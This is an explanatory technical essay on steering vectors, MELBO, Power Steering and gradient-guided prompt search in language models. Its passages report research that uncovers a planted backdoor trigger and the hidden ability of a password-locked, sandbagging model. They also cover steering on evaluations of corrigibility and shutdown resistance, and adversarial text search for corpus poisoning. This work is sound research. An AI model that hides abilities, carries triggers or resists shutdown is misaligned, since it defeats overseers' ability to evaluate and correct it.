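Vectors fitted to the same behaviour often point in different directions. The companion post reports very low cosine similarity between vectors fitted to different examples. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), even repeated fits to the same data from different random starts gave vectors with low similarity, and none came close to the difference of activations. Vectors that point in different directions can still rely on largely the same model components. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found this for difference-of-means, text-fitted and preference-trained vectors, which had cosines of only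 0.10 to 0.42. So it would be a mistake to treat a fitted vector as the only direction for a behaviour.

### Preferring one text to another

Fitting a vector to make a single text more likely also promotes all of that text's incidental features. Preference training instead compares two answers to the same question, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, turned to gradient descent after contrastive activation addition failed. One of their questions asks whether to keep a hoard of gold secret from the authorities. They appended the letter of the greedy option, added the wealth-seeking vector and had Llama 2 7B Chat continue the text. The model still wrote that it could not recommend claiming the wealth. The vector came from the activation at the answer letter, which evidently did not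 represent greedy behaviour.

Their method, BiPO, defines the gain of a text as its log-probability with the vector minus its log-probability without. The loss for a pair of responses is

(4)  −log σ( β × [ gain(target) − gain(opposite) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off. At random, about half the steps use −*v* instead of *v* and swap the two responses, so that subtracting the finished vector produces the opposite behaviour.

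The vector starts at zero, where both gains are zero. The first step therefore follows the fixed-text gradient of the target response minus that of the opposite response. If both responses open with the same words, the contributions of those words cancel exactly. Later steps give less weight to pairs that the vector already separates well.

Cao and colleagues had GPT-4 rate free-form answers from 1 to 4. On Llama 2 7B Chat, their power-seeking vector raised the average from 1.67 to 2.38 when added and lowered it to 1.20 when subtracted. The hallucination vector raised its average from 1.37 to 2.64. For all four personas tested, BiPO moved the ratings over a wider range than contrastive activation addition did.

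That advantage disappears when the target text is very unlike what the model would normally write. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspect that the comparison with the unsteered model causes this, and the arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose the target response starts 100 units of log-probability below the ordinary one, and β is 0.1, as in their tests. Once the vector has closed 30 units of that gap, the pair's gradient has only about a tenth of its original weight, although the target is still 70 units below the ordinary response.

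The RePS loss drops the comparison with the unsteered model. It divides each response's log-probability by its length, and gives the target extra weight if the unsteered model assigns it a low probability. A second term removes the vector's direction from the activations and trains the model to favour the ordinary response.

### Comparisons on AxBench

Most of the direct numerical comparisons come from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark in which a model must work a given concept, such as "terms related to apple trees", into its answers to unrelated instructions. Each concept comes with 72 training responses written by another model, which was prompted to include the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent".

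At test time, a judge model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which a single low rating reduces more than it would an ordinary average. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 1.0 and an ordinary average of 1.5.

The most recent broad comparison is *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, by Bao, Li and colleagues (2026). They trained the usual vectors, which act on every token, and also vectors that act on only four tokens of the prompt. The BiPO scores below are Wu and colleagues' results on the same data.

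| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | – |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.217 | – |
| Text likelihood | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Text likelihood, four prompt tokens | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Preference loss, four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

Fitting a steering vector to text scores more than twice as high as using the difference of means, and training with a good preference loss scores slightly higher still. BiPO scores lower than the difference of means here, although Cao and colleagues found the reverse for personas.

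Prompting is much harder to beat. The best vectors score higher than prompting on the smallest model and slightly higher on Qwen, but lower on Gemma 2 9B. In Wu and colleagues' tests on the newer Gemma 3 models, RePS scored 1.230 against 1.486 for prompting at 12 billion parameters, and 1.269 against 1.547 at 27 billion. Dunefsky's post cites a Google DeepMind report in which optimised vectors no longer beat prompting on a truthfulness test with Gemini 1.5.

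The steering strength α used during training matters as much as the loss. With α fixed at 1, text-fitted vectors scored 0.072 on the 2B model and 0.024 on the 9B model. Drawing α at random at each step gave the scores in the table, 0.663 and 0.788. Bao and colleagues learn α together with the direction, which raised those scores to 0.736 and 0.821 and removed the need to search separately for the best α.

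The scores also don't measure how much steering harms performance on other tasks. Applying text-fitted vectors at every token cut Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 93% to 8.6%. Accuracy was 68.4% with four prompt tokens and 88.6% with prompting. Cao and colleagues had found almost no loss on multiple-choice knowledge questions, but those require only a single-letter answer, and the vectors they used were probably weaker.

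*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) isolates the effect of the objective by comparing three ways to obtain a constant vector added at one layer: taking a difference of means, maximising the likelihood of chosen text, and matching the model's activations when a prompt asks for the behaviour. On Gemma 2 9B, the AxBench scores were 0.322 for difference of means, 0.633 for text likelihood and 0.903 for matching activations. On the 2B model, with the vector at layer 20, they were 0.178, 0.504 and 0.311, so matching activations fell to second, behind text likelihood.

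They also steered three models towards personas such as sycophancy. At the level of coherence that prompting reached, text-fitted vectors scored 43 to 52 out of 100, difference-of-means vectors 29 to 35, and prompting 72 to 96.

### Wording, opening tokens or behaviour

The likelihood objective rewards only the target's exact wording, not replies that show the same behaviour in other words. A vector can still pick up the behaviour if that is the easiest way to make the target likely, or if many targets share the behaviour and little else. Dunefsky and Cohan found a sign of this when vectors fitted to make a model write insecure code also caused harmful answers to unrelated questions. The missing "Just kidding!" suggests the opposite, since the model dropped the phrase but kept the correction. A fitted vector therefore needs a separate test on newly written text, such as the one Nwadike and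 colleagues ran on vectors fitted to final answers.

Format instructions give a cleaner test, because a program can check features such as the number of sections in a reply. Heyman and Vandeputte prompted four models to follow such instructions, kept mostly successful and coherent replies, and fitted a constant single-layer vector to them. They then removed the instruction and generated new replies with the vector applied. On Phi-3 mini, 11.6% of these replies followed the format, compared with 11.9% without steering. Two Gemma models gained two percentage points or less, and only Mistral 7B improved noticeably, from 6.8% to 19.0%. Prompting with the instruction produced the right format in 62% to 86% of replies.

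Phi-3 mini rose to 62.8% when the researchers kept the likelihood objective but let the strength vary from token to token, so the target text was not the main obstacle. This fits what they saw inside prompted models, where the prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. A vector applied at constant strength cannot act only where a new section should begin. However, they fixed the overall strength at 1 in these tests, so a search over strengths might have helped the constant vectors somewhat.

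*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of opening tokens. The researchers trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning on maths problems, rewarding correct answers in text the model sampled itself. Even so, the vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math 7B mostly made the model begin its reply with "To". Appending "To" to each prompt without the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. For Llama 3.1 8B, the favoured opening was "Step", and appending that word worked better than the vector under greedy decoding.

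Vectors at other layers did more. The one for Qwen's second-to-last layer raised accuracy further. It also promoted "To", along with words such as "calculations" and symbols that begin a code comment. Sinii and colleagues suggest that these words may keep the model from ending its solution too early. Most of the vector's effect passed through the feed-forward part of the final layer.

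## Directions to which later layers respond most

Fitting a vector to text requires a target text, but two related methods, MELBO and Power Steering, do not. The researcher picks an early layer and a later one, searches for the vector that most changes the later layer's activations when added at the early one, and then reads what the steered model writes. The search uses derivatives of activations on a prompt, without any continuation or token probabilities.

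### Searching for the largest change

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, proposed the search. MELBO abbreviates the problem in their title, and the name now also stands for the method. In its simplest form, the search chooses *v* to maximise

(5)  Σₜ ‖*h*ₜ(*v*) − *h*ₜ(0)‖²  with ‖*v*‖ = *R*

The double bars denote length, and *h*ₜ(*v*) is the later layer's activation at token position *t* when we apply *v* at every position of the early layer. The length of *v* needs a limit, as it does for vectors fitted to text, and here we fix it at *R*.

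The optimiser has to start from a random vector because at *v* = 0 the sum is at its minimum, zero, so the gradient is also zero. Different random starts lead to different vectors. Mack and Turner train dozens of vectors on a single prompt, often forcing them to be perpendicular so that the search doesn't keep returning the same one.

If *R* is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. In most of their examples, Mack and Turner found a "Goldilocks" length in between, where the text was fluent but clearly different from the usual reply. Random vectors of that length at most made the model rephrase itself. These are impressions from reading outputs rather than measured rates. Other kinds of vector also have a useful middle range. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) labelled 1.4 million steered replies from three small models.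 With difference-of-means vectors and vectors from trained classifiers, the success rate rose and then fell as the steering strength grew.

Some vectors produced behaviours that nobody would have thought to look for. One made Qwen-14B-Chat treat everyday questions as questions about the video game Minecraft. When asked how to tame a wolf, the steered model explained how to do it in the game but wrongly recommended fish. The unsteered model answers correctly if the question mentions Minecraft, so the vector had also disturbed the model's recall.

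Mack and Turner ran a cleaner test by planting a behaviour themselves. They trained a small Qwen model to do simple sums normally but say it loved cheese if the first two numbers were both zero. Using one ordinary sum as the prompt, they searched for 100 vectors, and at least one produced the cheese response. Searches for subtler planted behaviours failed.

In another test, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not been trained for chat was given an example sum with only the final answer. It copied that format and usually got the next sum wrong. Seven of 32 vectors made it write out its working, and one of the seven raised accuracy on new sums from 11% to 63%. Mack later used a faster training procedure on a maths model that other researchers had trained to hide its ability unless given a password. This raised the model's accuracy without the password from 3% to 23%. The week-long project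 *ARENA4.0 Capstone* repeated the original search on Llama 3.2 1B and also found several vectors with recognisable effects.

### Singular vectors

For a very short *v*, the change in each later activation is approximately a Jacobian times *v*. If we stack the Jacobians for all token positions into one tall matrix *J*, the sum in formula (5) becomes ‖*Jv*‖². The length *R* only scales the result, so the remaining problem is to find the direction that *J* stretches most.

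Among vectors *v* of length one, the one that makes *Jv* longest is the top right singular vector of *J*, and the length of *Jv* is the corresponding singular value. Geometrically, *Jv* traces out a stretched sphere as *v* runs over all vectors of length one, and the top right singular vector reaches the tip of the longest axis. The next right singular vector is the one that *J* stretches most among those perpendicular to the first, and so on.

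Ayyub and Strand (2026) steer with these vectors in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*. They call the method Power Steering, after power iteration, the algorithm that computes the vectors.

Mack had already tried an equivalent method. In a comment on the MELBO post, he reported looking at the top eigenvectors of the objective's Hessian at *v* = 0. Near zero the objective is ‖*Jv*‖², so its Hessian is 2*J*ᵀ*J*, whose eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of *J*. On one prompt and a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering with these vectors had no interesting effect at any vector length, and Mack concluded that the full search was necessary. Ayyub later got strong effects from a newer Qwen model of about the same size, so model size alone doesn't explain the difference. The prompt or the choice of layers may have mattered more.

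### Power iteration, step by step

We can use the toy model again. At the point (1, 2), its Jacobian has rows (2, 3) and (2, 1). This time, let *f* and *g* be the two numbers in a later layer's activation. Power iteration starts from any vector, multiplies it by *J*, multiplies the result by *J*ᵀ, rescales to length one and repeats. Starting from (1, 0):

| Round | *v* | *Jv* | *J*ᵀ(*Jv*) | Rescaled |
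|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (8, 8) | (0.707, 0.707) |
| 2 | (0.707, 0.707) | (3.54, 2.12) | (11.31, 12.73) | (0.664, 0.747) |
| 3 | (0.664, 0.747) | (3.57, 2.08) | (11.29, 12.79) | (0.662, 0.750) |

The exact answer is also (0.662, 0.750) to three decimals. The iteration converges quickly because the two singular values, 4.13 and 0.97, are far apart. The starting vector is a mixture of both singular vectors, and each round multiplies each part by the square of its singular value, 17.1 for the first and 0.94 for the second. The unwanted second part therefore shrinks about 18-fold relative to the first in every round.

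Power iteration is close to what MELBO's optimiser does. The gradient of ‖*Jv*‖² is 2*J*ᵀ*Jv*, so each round of power iteration replaces *v* with the rescaled gradient, whereas MELBO would take a small step.

Power Steering only approximates the true response to a push of realistic size. For a push of length 1 along the singular vector, the Jacobian predicts a change of length 4.13 in the later activation. The true change is 4.76, or 3.51 if we push the opposite way. Formula (5) with *R* = 1 instead gives a vector of about (0.78, 0.62), which produces a change of 4.85.

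The example also shows that, when a search has no target, the direction with the largest effect on a layer can have less effect on what the model writes than another direction. The singular vector lies between the gradients of *f* and *g* and raises both, so it doesn't isolate either. If *f* and *g* were the logits of the only two possible tokens, only their difference would affect the output. The Jacobian predicts that a push of length 1 would change this difference by 2.0 along *y* alone, but by only 1.5 along the singular vector.

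In a real model *J* is too large to build, so Ayyub's procedure gets the same products from backpropagation:

1. Run the prompt with a zero vector added at the early layer, and keep the later layer's activations.
2. Backpropagate a placeholder vector *u* from the later layer, which gives *J*ᵀ*u* as a function of *u*.
3. Take the dot product of *v* with *J*ᵀ*u*, and differentiate it with respect to *u*. The dot product equals that of *Jv* with *u*, so its derivative is *Jv*.
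4. Backpropagate *Jv* to get *J*ᵀ*Jv*, and rescale it.

Five rounds were enough for every model and layer pair that Ayyub tried. Ayyub and Strand estimate that each layer pair takes about 15 forward passes, at three per round, which is a fraction of what MELBO needs. They find several singular vectors at once by running the same steps on a block of vectors and making them perpendicular again after each round. Finding 12 vectors for every pair of layers in Qwen3-8B took about half an hour per prompt on eight A100 graphics processors.

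Convergence is rapid only when there is a gap between singular values. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (Haas, Gatine and colleagues, 2026) describes how training produces a few large singular values and many small ones, though in simpler networks than transformers. In Ayyub's models, the singular values after about the fifth were nearly equal. If two singular values are equal, *J* stretches every combination of their vectors by the same factor, so the later vectors in the list are partly arbitrary.

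### Unlocking arithmetic in a base model

In *Power Steering*, a post from March 2026, Ayyub describes the arithmetic experiment, which used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without chat training. As in the MELBO test, the prompt showed examples that gave only answers, followed by a new question such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" The unsteered model copied the format, guessed a number and was right about 6% of the time.

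Ayyub computed singular vectors for all 378 pairs of layers and generated text with them. The best vector acted at layer 7 and came from the Jacobian between layers 7 and 25. With it, the model worked through the sums one at a time, and accuracy rose to 90%. This vector had the second-largest singular value for that pair. Ayyub used the vector with the largest as an example of a bad one, so a stronger response in the later layer did not mean a more useful vector.

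Picking the best of so many vectors makes the 90% somewhat flattering. In a broader test, the same vector reached 80% on similar prompts. The table also includes a vector from layers 9 and 18:

| Vector | Same format as the search prompt | Two-digit addition | Three variables | Chained operations | Easy word problems | Harder word problems, in the style of the GSM8K benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
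| None | 7.5% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 11.2% | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| Layers 7 and 25 | 80.0% | 71.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 94.4% | 68.0% |
| Layers 9 and 18 | 82.5% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 54.0% |

The model already got 97.5% of plain multiplications right, so the vectors didn't teach it arithmetic. Ayyub suggests that they may only help it handle the format with letters. The unsteered model was also doing well on word problems, so steering had little room to improve its results and could make them worse. Ayyub tuned the steering strength on the letter format and didn't change it afterwards, so the loss on harder problems might be smaller at another strength.

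Another measurement fits the idea that steering strengthened something already present in the model. Ayyub projected the unsteered model's activations onto the vector from layers 7 and 25. For arithmetic prompts like those used in the search, the projection was 3.7 times as large as the projection onto a random direction. For word problems unrelated to maths, it was only 0.6 times as large.

The experiments sampled text with some randomness. Under greedy decoding, the steered model sometimes went back to its default behaviour, possibly because steering can make a new opening common without making it the most likely one. For example, if steering raises the chance that a reply starts by showing the working from 5% to 45%, nearly half of the sampled replies will do so, but greedy decoding will still choose the default opening.

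### Comparison with difference-of-means vectors

Ayyub and Strand compared MELBO, Power Steering and difference-of-means vectors on Qwen3-14B, using seven of Anthropic's multiple-choice evaluations of risky tendencies in AI systems. They scored each vector by the difference between the first-token logits of the two answers, and also had a judge model rate sampled replies. MELBO and Power Steering both moved behaviour more than difference-of-means did, and their vectors transferred better from one evaluation to another. Power Steering performed almost as well as MELBO on first-token scores, but MELBO had a modest advantage on sampled replies.

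So the linear approximation made the results only slightly worse here, mainly in generated text. This could be because MELBO trains its vector at a fixed, realistic magnitude and can account for how the later layers respond to a change of that size. But MELBO doesn't use generated text during the search either, so it can't directly optimise for long replies.

The comparison in *Power Steering* used questions about corrigibility and survival instinct (resistance to being shut down). MELBO and Power Steering each used a single prompt, adding vectors at layer 7 and measuring responses at layer 32. The difference-of-means vector came from 150 prompts and was applied at layer 22. All the methods shifted the typical answer in the intended direction but left many individual answers on the wrong side, and all worked better for corrigibility than for survival instinct.

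This earlier comparison favours the methods without a target in two ways. Ayyub made 12 vectors with each of them, but only one with the difference-of-means method, and kept the one of the 12 that moved the answer logits best on the evaluation prompts. This selection also depends on the target behaviour, because although the search itself needs no labels, somebody has to know which answer counts as corrigible to pick a vector and a sign.

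One advantage of the difference-of-means vector was that it did not stop the model from choosing an answer at any strength tested. With MELBO and Power Steering, replies that gave no clear choice became much more common at high strengths, usually more so for one sign than the other.

Ayyub also tried adding up the Jacobians from 32 prompts and taking the singular vectors of the sum. This was no better than using a single prompt, even though the prompts came from both sets of questions. If a direction pushes the later layer one way on one prompt and the opposite way on another, the two responses cancel in the sum. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the singular vectors of an average Jacobian can be very different from those of the individual Jacobians. Averaging favours directions whose effect is large and consistent across contexts.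 Ayyub's result does not show whether the 32 prompts shared such a direction that was also useful for steering.

### Large internal changes with little effect on the text

Twelve vectors for every pair of layers would produce too many replies to read, so Ayyub measured the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token predictions and generated text only for layer pairs where at least one vector gave a value above 0.5. A low value was a good reason to skip a pair, but a high value often did not correspond to a meaningful change in the text. Sometimes only the formatting changed, and at other times the model wrote one nonsensical token and then continued almost normally.

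Suppose a model opens 90% of its replies with a plain sentence and 10% with a heading, and steering swaps the two proportions. The KL divergence is then 1.76, more than three times Ayyub's threshold, even though the rest of each reply might have the same content as before.

The strength of the push also complicates the comparison between layers. Ayyub first used one fixed strength everywhere, but typical activations in Qwen3-8B were about 50 times longer in some layers than in others, so early-layer vectors produced incoherent text and late-layer vectors seemed weaker than they were. Setting each push to 35% of the residual stream's length at that layer largely fixed both problems. Ayyub also tested only one sign of each vector when mapping the layers. Since *v* and −*v* are equally good singular vectors, the map may have missed useful directions.

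High sensitivity can be a warning sign. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that the most sensitive directions cause erratic, input-dependent changes in behaviour.

### Why the method works best near a choice

Ayyub and Strand found useful vectors most easily on prompts where the model might already have given either of two responses, such as accepting or declining a change to itself. On code and storytelling prompts, the vectors mostly changed style, tone and layout.

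Softmax explains part of this. Suppose steering raises the logit of one answer by 1 relative to the only alternative. If that answer started at 50%, its probability rises to 73%. If it started at 1%, its probability rises to only 2.7%. The same logit increase therefore changes far more replies when the two options start out close. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that the more uncertain a model was at a token during step-by-step reasoning, the more easily they could steer it there. They didn't use Jacobian vectors, so their result supports the general point that close choices are easier to steer, rather than anything specific to Power Steering.

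The Jacobian probably contributes as well. If a prompt makes two responses plausible, later layers need to respond to whatever distinguishes them, so a direction that separates the two has a good chance of ranking high among the Jacobian's singular vectors. When a prompt asks for a story, the model makes many small choices, and the top directions may reflect wording or layout more than any single decision.

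Because each token is sampled based on the ones before it, a close choice, such as whether to consent to a change, then affects the rest of the reply. No single token in a story has so much influence over the rest, so steering that only slightly changes each prediction may never change the plot.

The arithmetic prompt looks like an exception, since the unsteered model almost never showed its working. Ayyub treats it as a separate case, in which steering unlocks an ability that the prompt left unused. It could also be a choice between answering at once and working the sum out, with the prompt's examples heavily favouring the first. Either way, the singular vectors come from responses that the later layers already have, and Ayyub suspects that Power Steering can only strengthen existing behaviours. MELBO might find more unusual behaviours, because its search can move to points where the Jacobian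 at the starting point is no longer a good guide.

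## Gradients with respect to the input text

Unlike adding a steering vector, changing the prompt does not require access to the model's activations every time it runs, and gradients can also help find new wordings. Backpropagation can continue to the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for its input tokens, and give a gradient for each one, whether the objective is the log-probability of a chosen text or the size of an activation. But a prompt has to consist of real tokens, whose embeddings are separate points, so every change of wording is a jump from one point to another.

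### Estimating the effect of a swap

Write *e*ₐ for the embedding of the current token, *e*ᵦ for the embedding of a possible replacement, and ∇ for the gradient of the objective with respect to the embedding at that position. Then

(6)  change in objective ≈ (*e*ᵦ − *e*ₐ) · ∇

This is the earlier rule for small pushes (multiply matching entries and add the results), with the difference between two embeddings as the push.

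The formula saves a lot of computation. A 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allow about a million single swaps, and testing them all would take about a million forward passes. One backward pass gives the gradients at all 20 positions, and multiplying them by the table of embeddings gives an estimate for every swap.

To see how the estimates can go wrong, suppose that embeddings have two numbers and that the objective is *f* = *x*² + 3*y*, as in the toy model. The current word is "tea", with embedding (1, 2), so *f* is 7 and the gradient is (2, 3). There are three candidates to replace it:

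| Candidate | Embedding | Difference from "tea" | Estimated change in *f* | True change in *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | (1, 4) | (0, 2) | +6 | +6 |
| milk | (3, 2) | (2, 0) | +4 | +8 |
| rain | (−3, 3) | (−4, 1) | −5 | +11 |

The estimates reverse the true order of the candidates. "Coffee" has the highest estimate but the smallest true gain, while the best replacement, "rain", looks harmful. The error equals the square of the change in *x*, so it is largest for "rain", the candidate farthest from "tea".

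We can do better by running the model on the two candidates with the highest estimates. We then choose "milk", which beats "coffee", but we still miss "rain" because its estimate isn't in the top two.

### Shortlisting and testing

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the swap estimate to find typing errors that make a news classifier mislabel stories. Changing the last letter of "mood" to "P" moved one story from the World section to Sci/Tech. Their method chooses each change by its estimated effect and recomputes the gradient before the next one. It also keeps several partly edited texts as candidates, in case the most promising first change doesn't lead to a mislabelled story.

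Three years later, in *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) looked for a few extra words that, placed after any film review, would lead a language model to fill in a blank with a word matching the review's sentiment. At each step they computed the gradient on a batch of reviews and used it to shortlist 10 or 100 tokens for one position. They then ran the model with each of these tokens on a separate batch and kept the best. Since *e*ₐ is the same for every candidate at a position, the shortlist depends only on *e*ᵦ · ∇.

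This search found the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which a person would be unlikely to try. With these words in the prompt, the RoBERTa model classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand.

Later methods mostly still use the gradient to shortlist candidates and then test each one. The shortlist takes about one forward and one backward pass, and each test takes another forward pass, so with 100 candidates, testing takes up nearly all the computing time.

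### How well the estimates rank the candidates

In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) compared the estimated and true rankings of swaps for text-retrieval models, which match search queries to passages. The estimates identified the best swap 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. A random guess among 30,000 tokens would be right about 0.003% of the time, so the estimates are very informative, but the swap they rank first is usually not the best one.

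A measurement on a language model is less encouraging. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) searched for text that strongly activates a chosen feature of Gemma 2 2B. The features are directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Many respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a particular word.

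For 50 features, they tried swaps drawn from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates. The swaps that helped were spread almost evenly over those ranks, though the largest gains clustered at the top. When they drew replacements from the model's own predictions instead, many of the helpful tokens had poor estimates. The ones ranked lowest were mostly punctuation and formatting. It therefore makes more sense to draw candidates at random from a long shortlist than to test only the top few.

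Another option is to consider only tokens whose embeddings are near the current token's, since a linear estimate is more accurate over short distances. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, did this to find glitch tokens, which a model cannot repeat correctly. They searched the 32 nearest neighbours at each step and, across ten models, found an average of 612 glitch tokens among the first 1,000 tokens checked in each. Larger neighbourhoods generally gave worse results, and searching the whole vocabulary gave much worse ones, which they attributed to less accurate estimates. But glitch tokens also tend to lie close together, so staying near one would help even if the estimates were no better.

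Input gradients may be more reliable for finding the words that matter than for choosing replacements. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) ranked input tokens by the length of a gradient at their embeddings, then replaced the top 5%, 10% or 20% with zeros. In all six models tested, this lowered the log-probability of the correct next token more than removing random tokens did. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses formula (6) to estimate how much each token contributes to a reward model's score.

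### Searching for readable text

A search that only maximises an activation usually ends in gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore maximise

activation + λ × average log-probability of the prompt's tokens

where a larger λ favours text that the model finds more predictable. Because the best λ varies from case to case, they run eight prompts side by side, each with its own λ. Every prompt starts as 12 random tokens. In each round the search shortlists 512 tokens per position, makes 32 copies of each prompt with one random swap from the shortlist, and runs the model on all 256 copies. For each λ, it keeps the copy with the highest total. This continues for 300 rounds, and every 30 rounds the search throws away all but one prompt to avoid getting stuck.

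In Pythia-12B, the search found a neuron that responds to "for example", "i.e." and even the misspelling "exmaple". Combinations such as "i.e. for example" activated it more strongly, although they rarely occur in ordinary text. Across 60 runs on this neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, depending on the starting point.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested the same search on 205 features. Among texts within a set range of predictability, the texts it found activated the feature more strongly than the best examples from a training corpus in 95% of cases, and more strongly than prompts written by GPT-4o in 97%.

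Their second task shows how a search can satisfy a one-token objective without conveying the intended meaning. The search rewrites one sentence of a short story to make a chosen word a more likely continuation. In one story, economists study a politician's healthcare plan and find it either "sound" or "rash". To promote "rash", the search inserted a nearly meaningless sentence mentioning shingles and fever, which makes the word more likely in its medical sense. The logit difference moved as intended, but a model continuing from there might well write about a skin condition instead of a hasty plan.

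Rewarding predictable text does not clearly make the results easier for people to understand. When Cardoso and colleagues added this reward to an ordinary gradient-guided search, strong activations became harder to find, and raters found the texts no easier to interpret. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes a search for prompts that reproduce the effect of an existing prompt. In that search, rewarding predictable text made the wording more natural but did not bring its effect any closer to that of the original prompt.

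### Soft prompts and rounding

This searching is unnecessary if the prompt doesn't have to be text. A soft prompt consists of free vectors, each the size of an embedding, that replace words at the input. The researcher fits them by gradient descent, as with a steering vector. Problems arise when the researcher tries to turn the fitted vectors back into words.

The obvious way to get back to tokens is to replace each vector with the nearest token embedding. In the toy example, a step of length 2 along the gradient moves "tea" from (1, 2) to about (2.11, 3.66), which raises *f* by 8.4. The nearest token is "coffee", which raises *f* by only 6, the smallest gain of the three candidates.

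Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that a soft prompt's nearest tokens can reveal little about what it does. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, with an added penalty for straying from the embeddings of an unrelated text. They used 62 such texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. On average, the trained prompts lost about 2% of their accuracy or less, yet on four of the five tasks their nearest tokens were at least a 94% match for the unrelated text. The nearest tokens of a prompt that classifies film reviews can therefore be instructions for a different task. Many vectors share the same nearest token, and the model can respond to them very differently.

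*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) describes a method that rounds the free vectors to real tokens at each step of the search, computes the gradient at those tokens, and applies it to the unrounded vectors. Small changes can then build up over many steps until a vector rounds to a different token.

### Reproducing a steering vector with text

In the ETH Zürich thesis *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) tested whether added text can have the same effect as a steering vector for answering English questions in German. The vector was the difference between the mean activations on German question-and-answer pairs and on their English counterparts.

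Akar added the vector at four layers of the model, at the fixed formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply, and recorded the resulting activations. Akar then removed the vector and used a gradient-guided search to look for 20 tokens that, when appended to the question, would produce the same activations at the same positions. The search minimized the squared distance to the recorded activations, summed over positions and layers. It ran for 250 steps and tested 512 candidates at each step. Akar ran a separate search for each of 30 test questions and checked the replies with a language-detection program.

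| Method, at steering strength 2 | German replies, Gemma 2 2B | German replies, Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector itself | 90.0% | – |
| 20 tokens, matching the activations | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| 20 tokens, promoting a German opening sentence | 36.7% | 83.3% |
| 20 free vectors, matching the activations | 93.3% | 70.0% |

On Gemma, the text did almost as well as the vector, falling short by one question out of 30. It did much better than text optimised with the fixed-text objective to make the model open with "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"). That objective rewards only the exact wording. Akar tried only one target sentence, so another might have worked better.

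Using real tokens instead of free vectors reduces the share of German replies more at lower strength. At strength 1, free vectors produced German replies to 96.7% of the questions on Gemma, compared with 53.3% for real tokens. (Qwen's lower score for free vectors at strength 2 came from empty replies, probably because the push was too strong.) But when Akar rounded the free vectors to their nearest tokens, none of the replies were in German.

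Text optimised on several questions at once was less reliable. A single text fitted to 20 questions on Gemma 2 2B worked for 90% of them and 73.3% of new questions, but its success rate on the larger Gemma 2 9B was only 5%. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the text into fluent language halfway through the search, the final text worked for 96.7% of new questions and had a 100% success rate on the larger model. The rewriting may have made the text more like a plain request for German.

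Replying in German is a favourable test case, because a short instruction can specify it directly and a reply that begins in German will usually stay in German. A text that reproduces the right activations just before the reply may work less well for a behaviour that develops over several paragraphs.

Akar also ran the experiment in reverse, measuring how each optimised text changed Gemma's activations and averaging the changes over the 30 questions. Adding this average at strength 2 in place of the text produced German replies to 80% of the questions. Adding the change from each question's own text produced German replies to only 63.3%, perhaps because averaging removes changes that are specific to one text.

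## How much of the gradient concerns the next token

The gradient of a fixed text with respect to one activation includes a direct effect on the next token and effects on later tokens through attention. If the direct effect accounts for most of the gradient, a direction computed from a long passage is mostly a direction for the next token.

For an activation just before a 300-token continuation, formula (2) has one term for the next token and 299 for later tokens, but we can't tell from the count whether the next-token term is larger than the sum of the others. A later term is small if later positions draw little from the activation's position through attention, and terms that point in different directions partly cancel.

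### Training a model without the later terms

In 2024, Wu and colleagues studied this question using the gradients that train a model, which split in the same way. They asked why activations at one position often contain information about words several positions ahead. One possibility, which they call pre-caching, is that training makes the model compute things for use at later positions, even though they are useless for the next token. The other, which they call breadcrumbs, is that whatever helps most with the next token also happens to help later.

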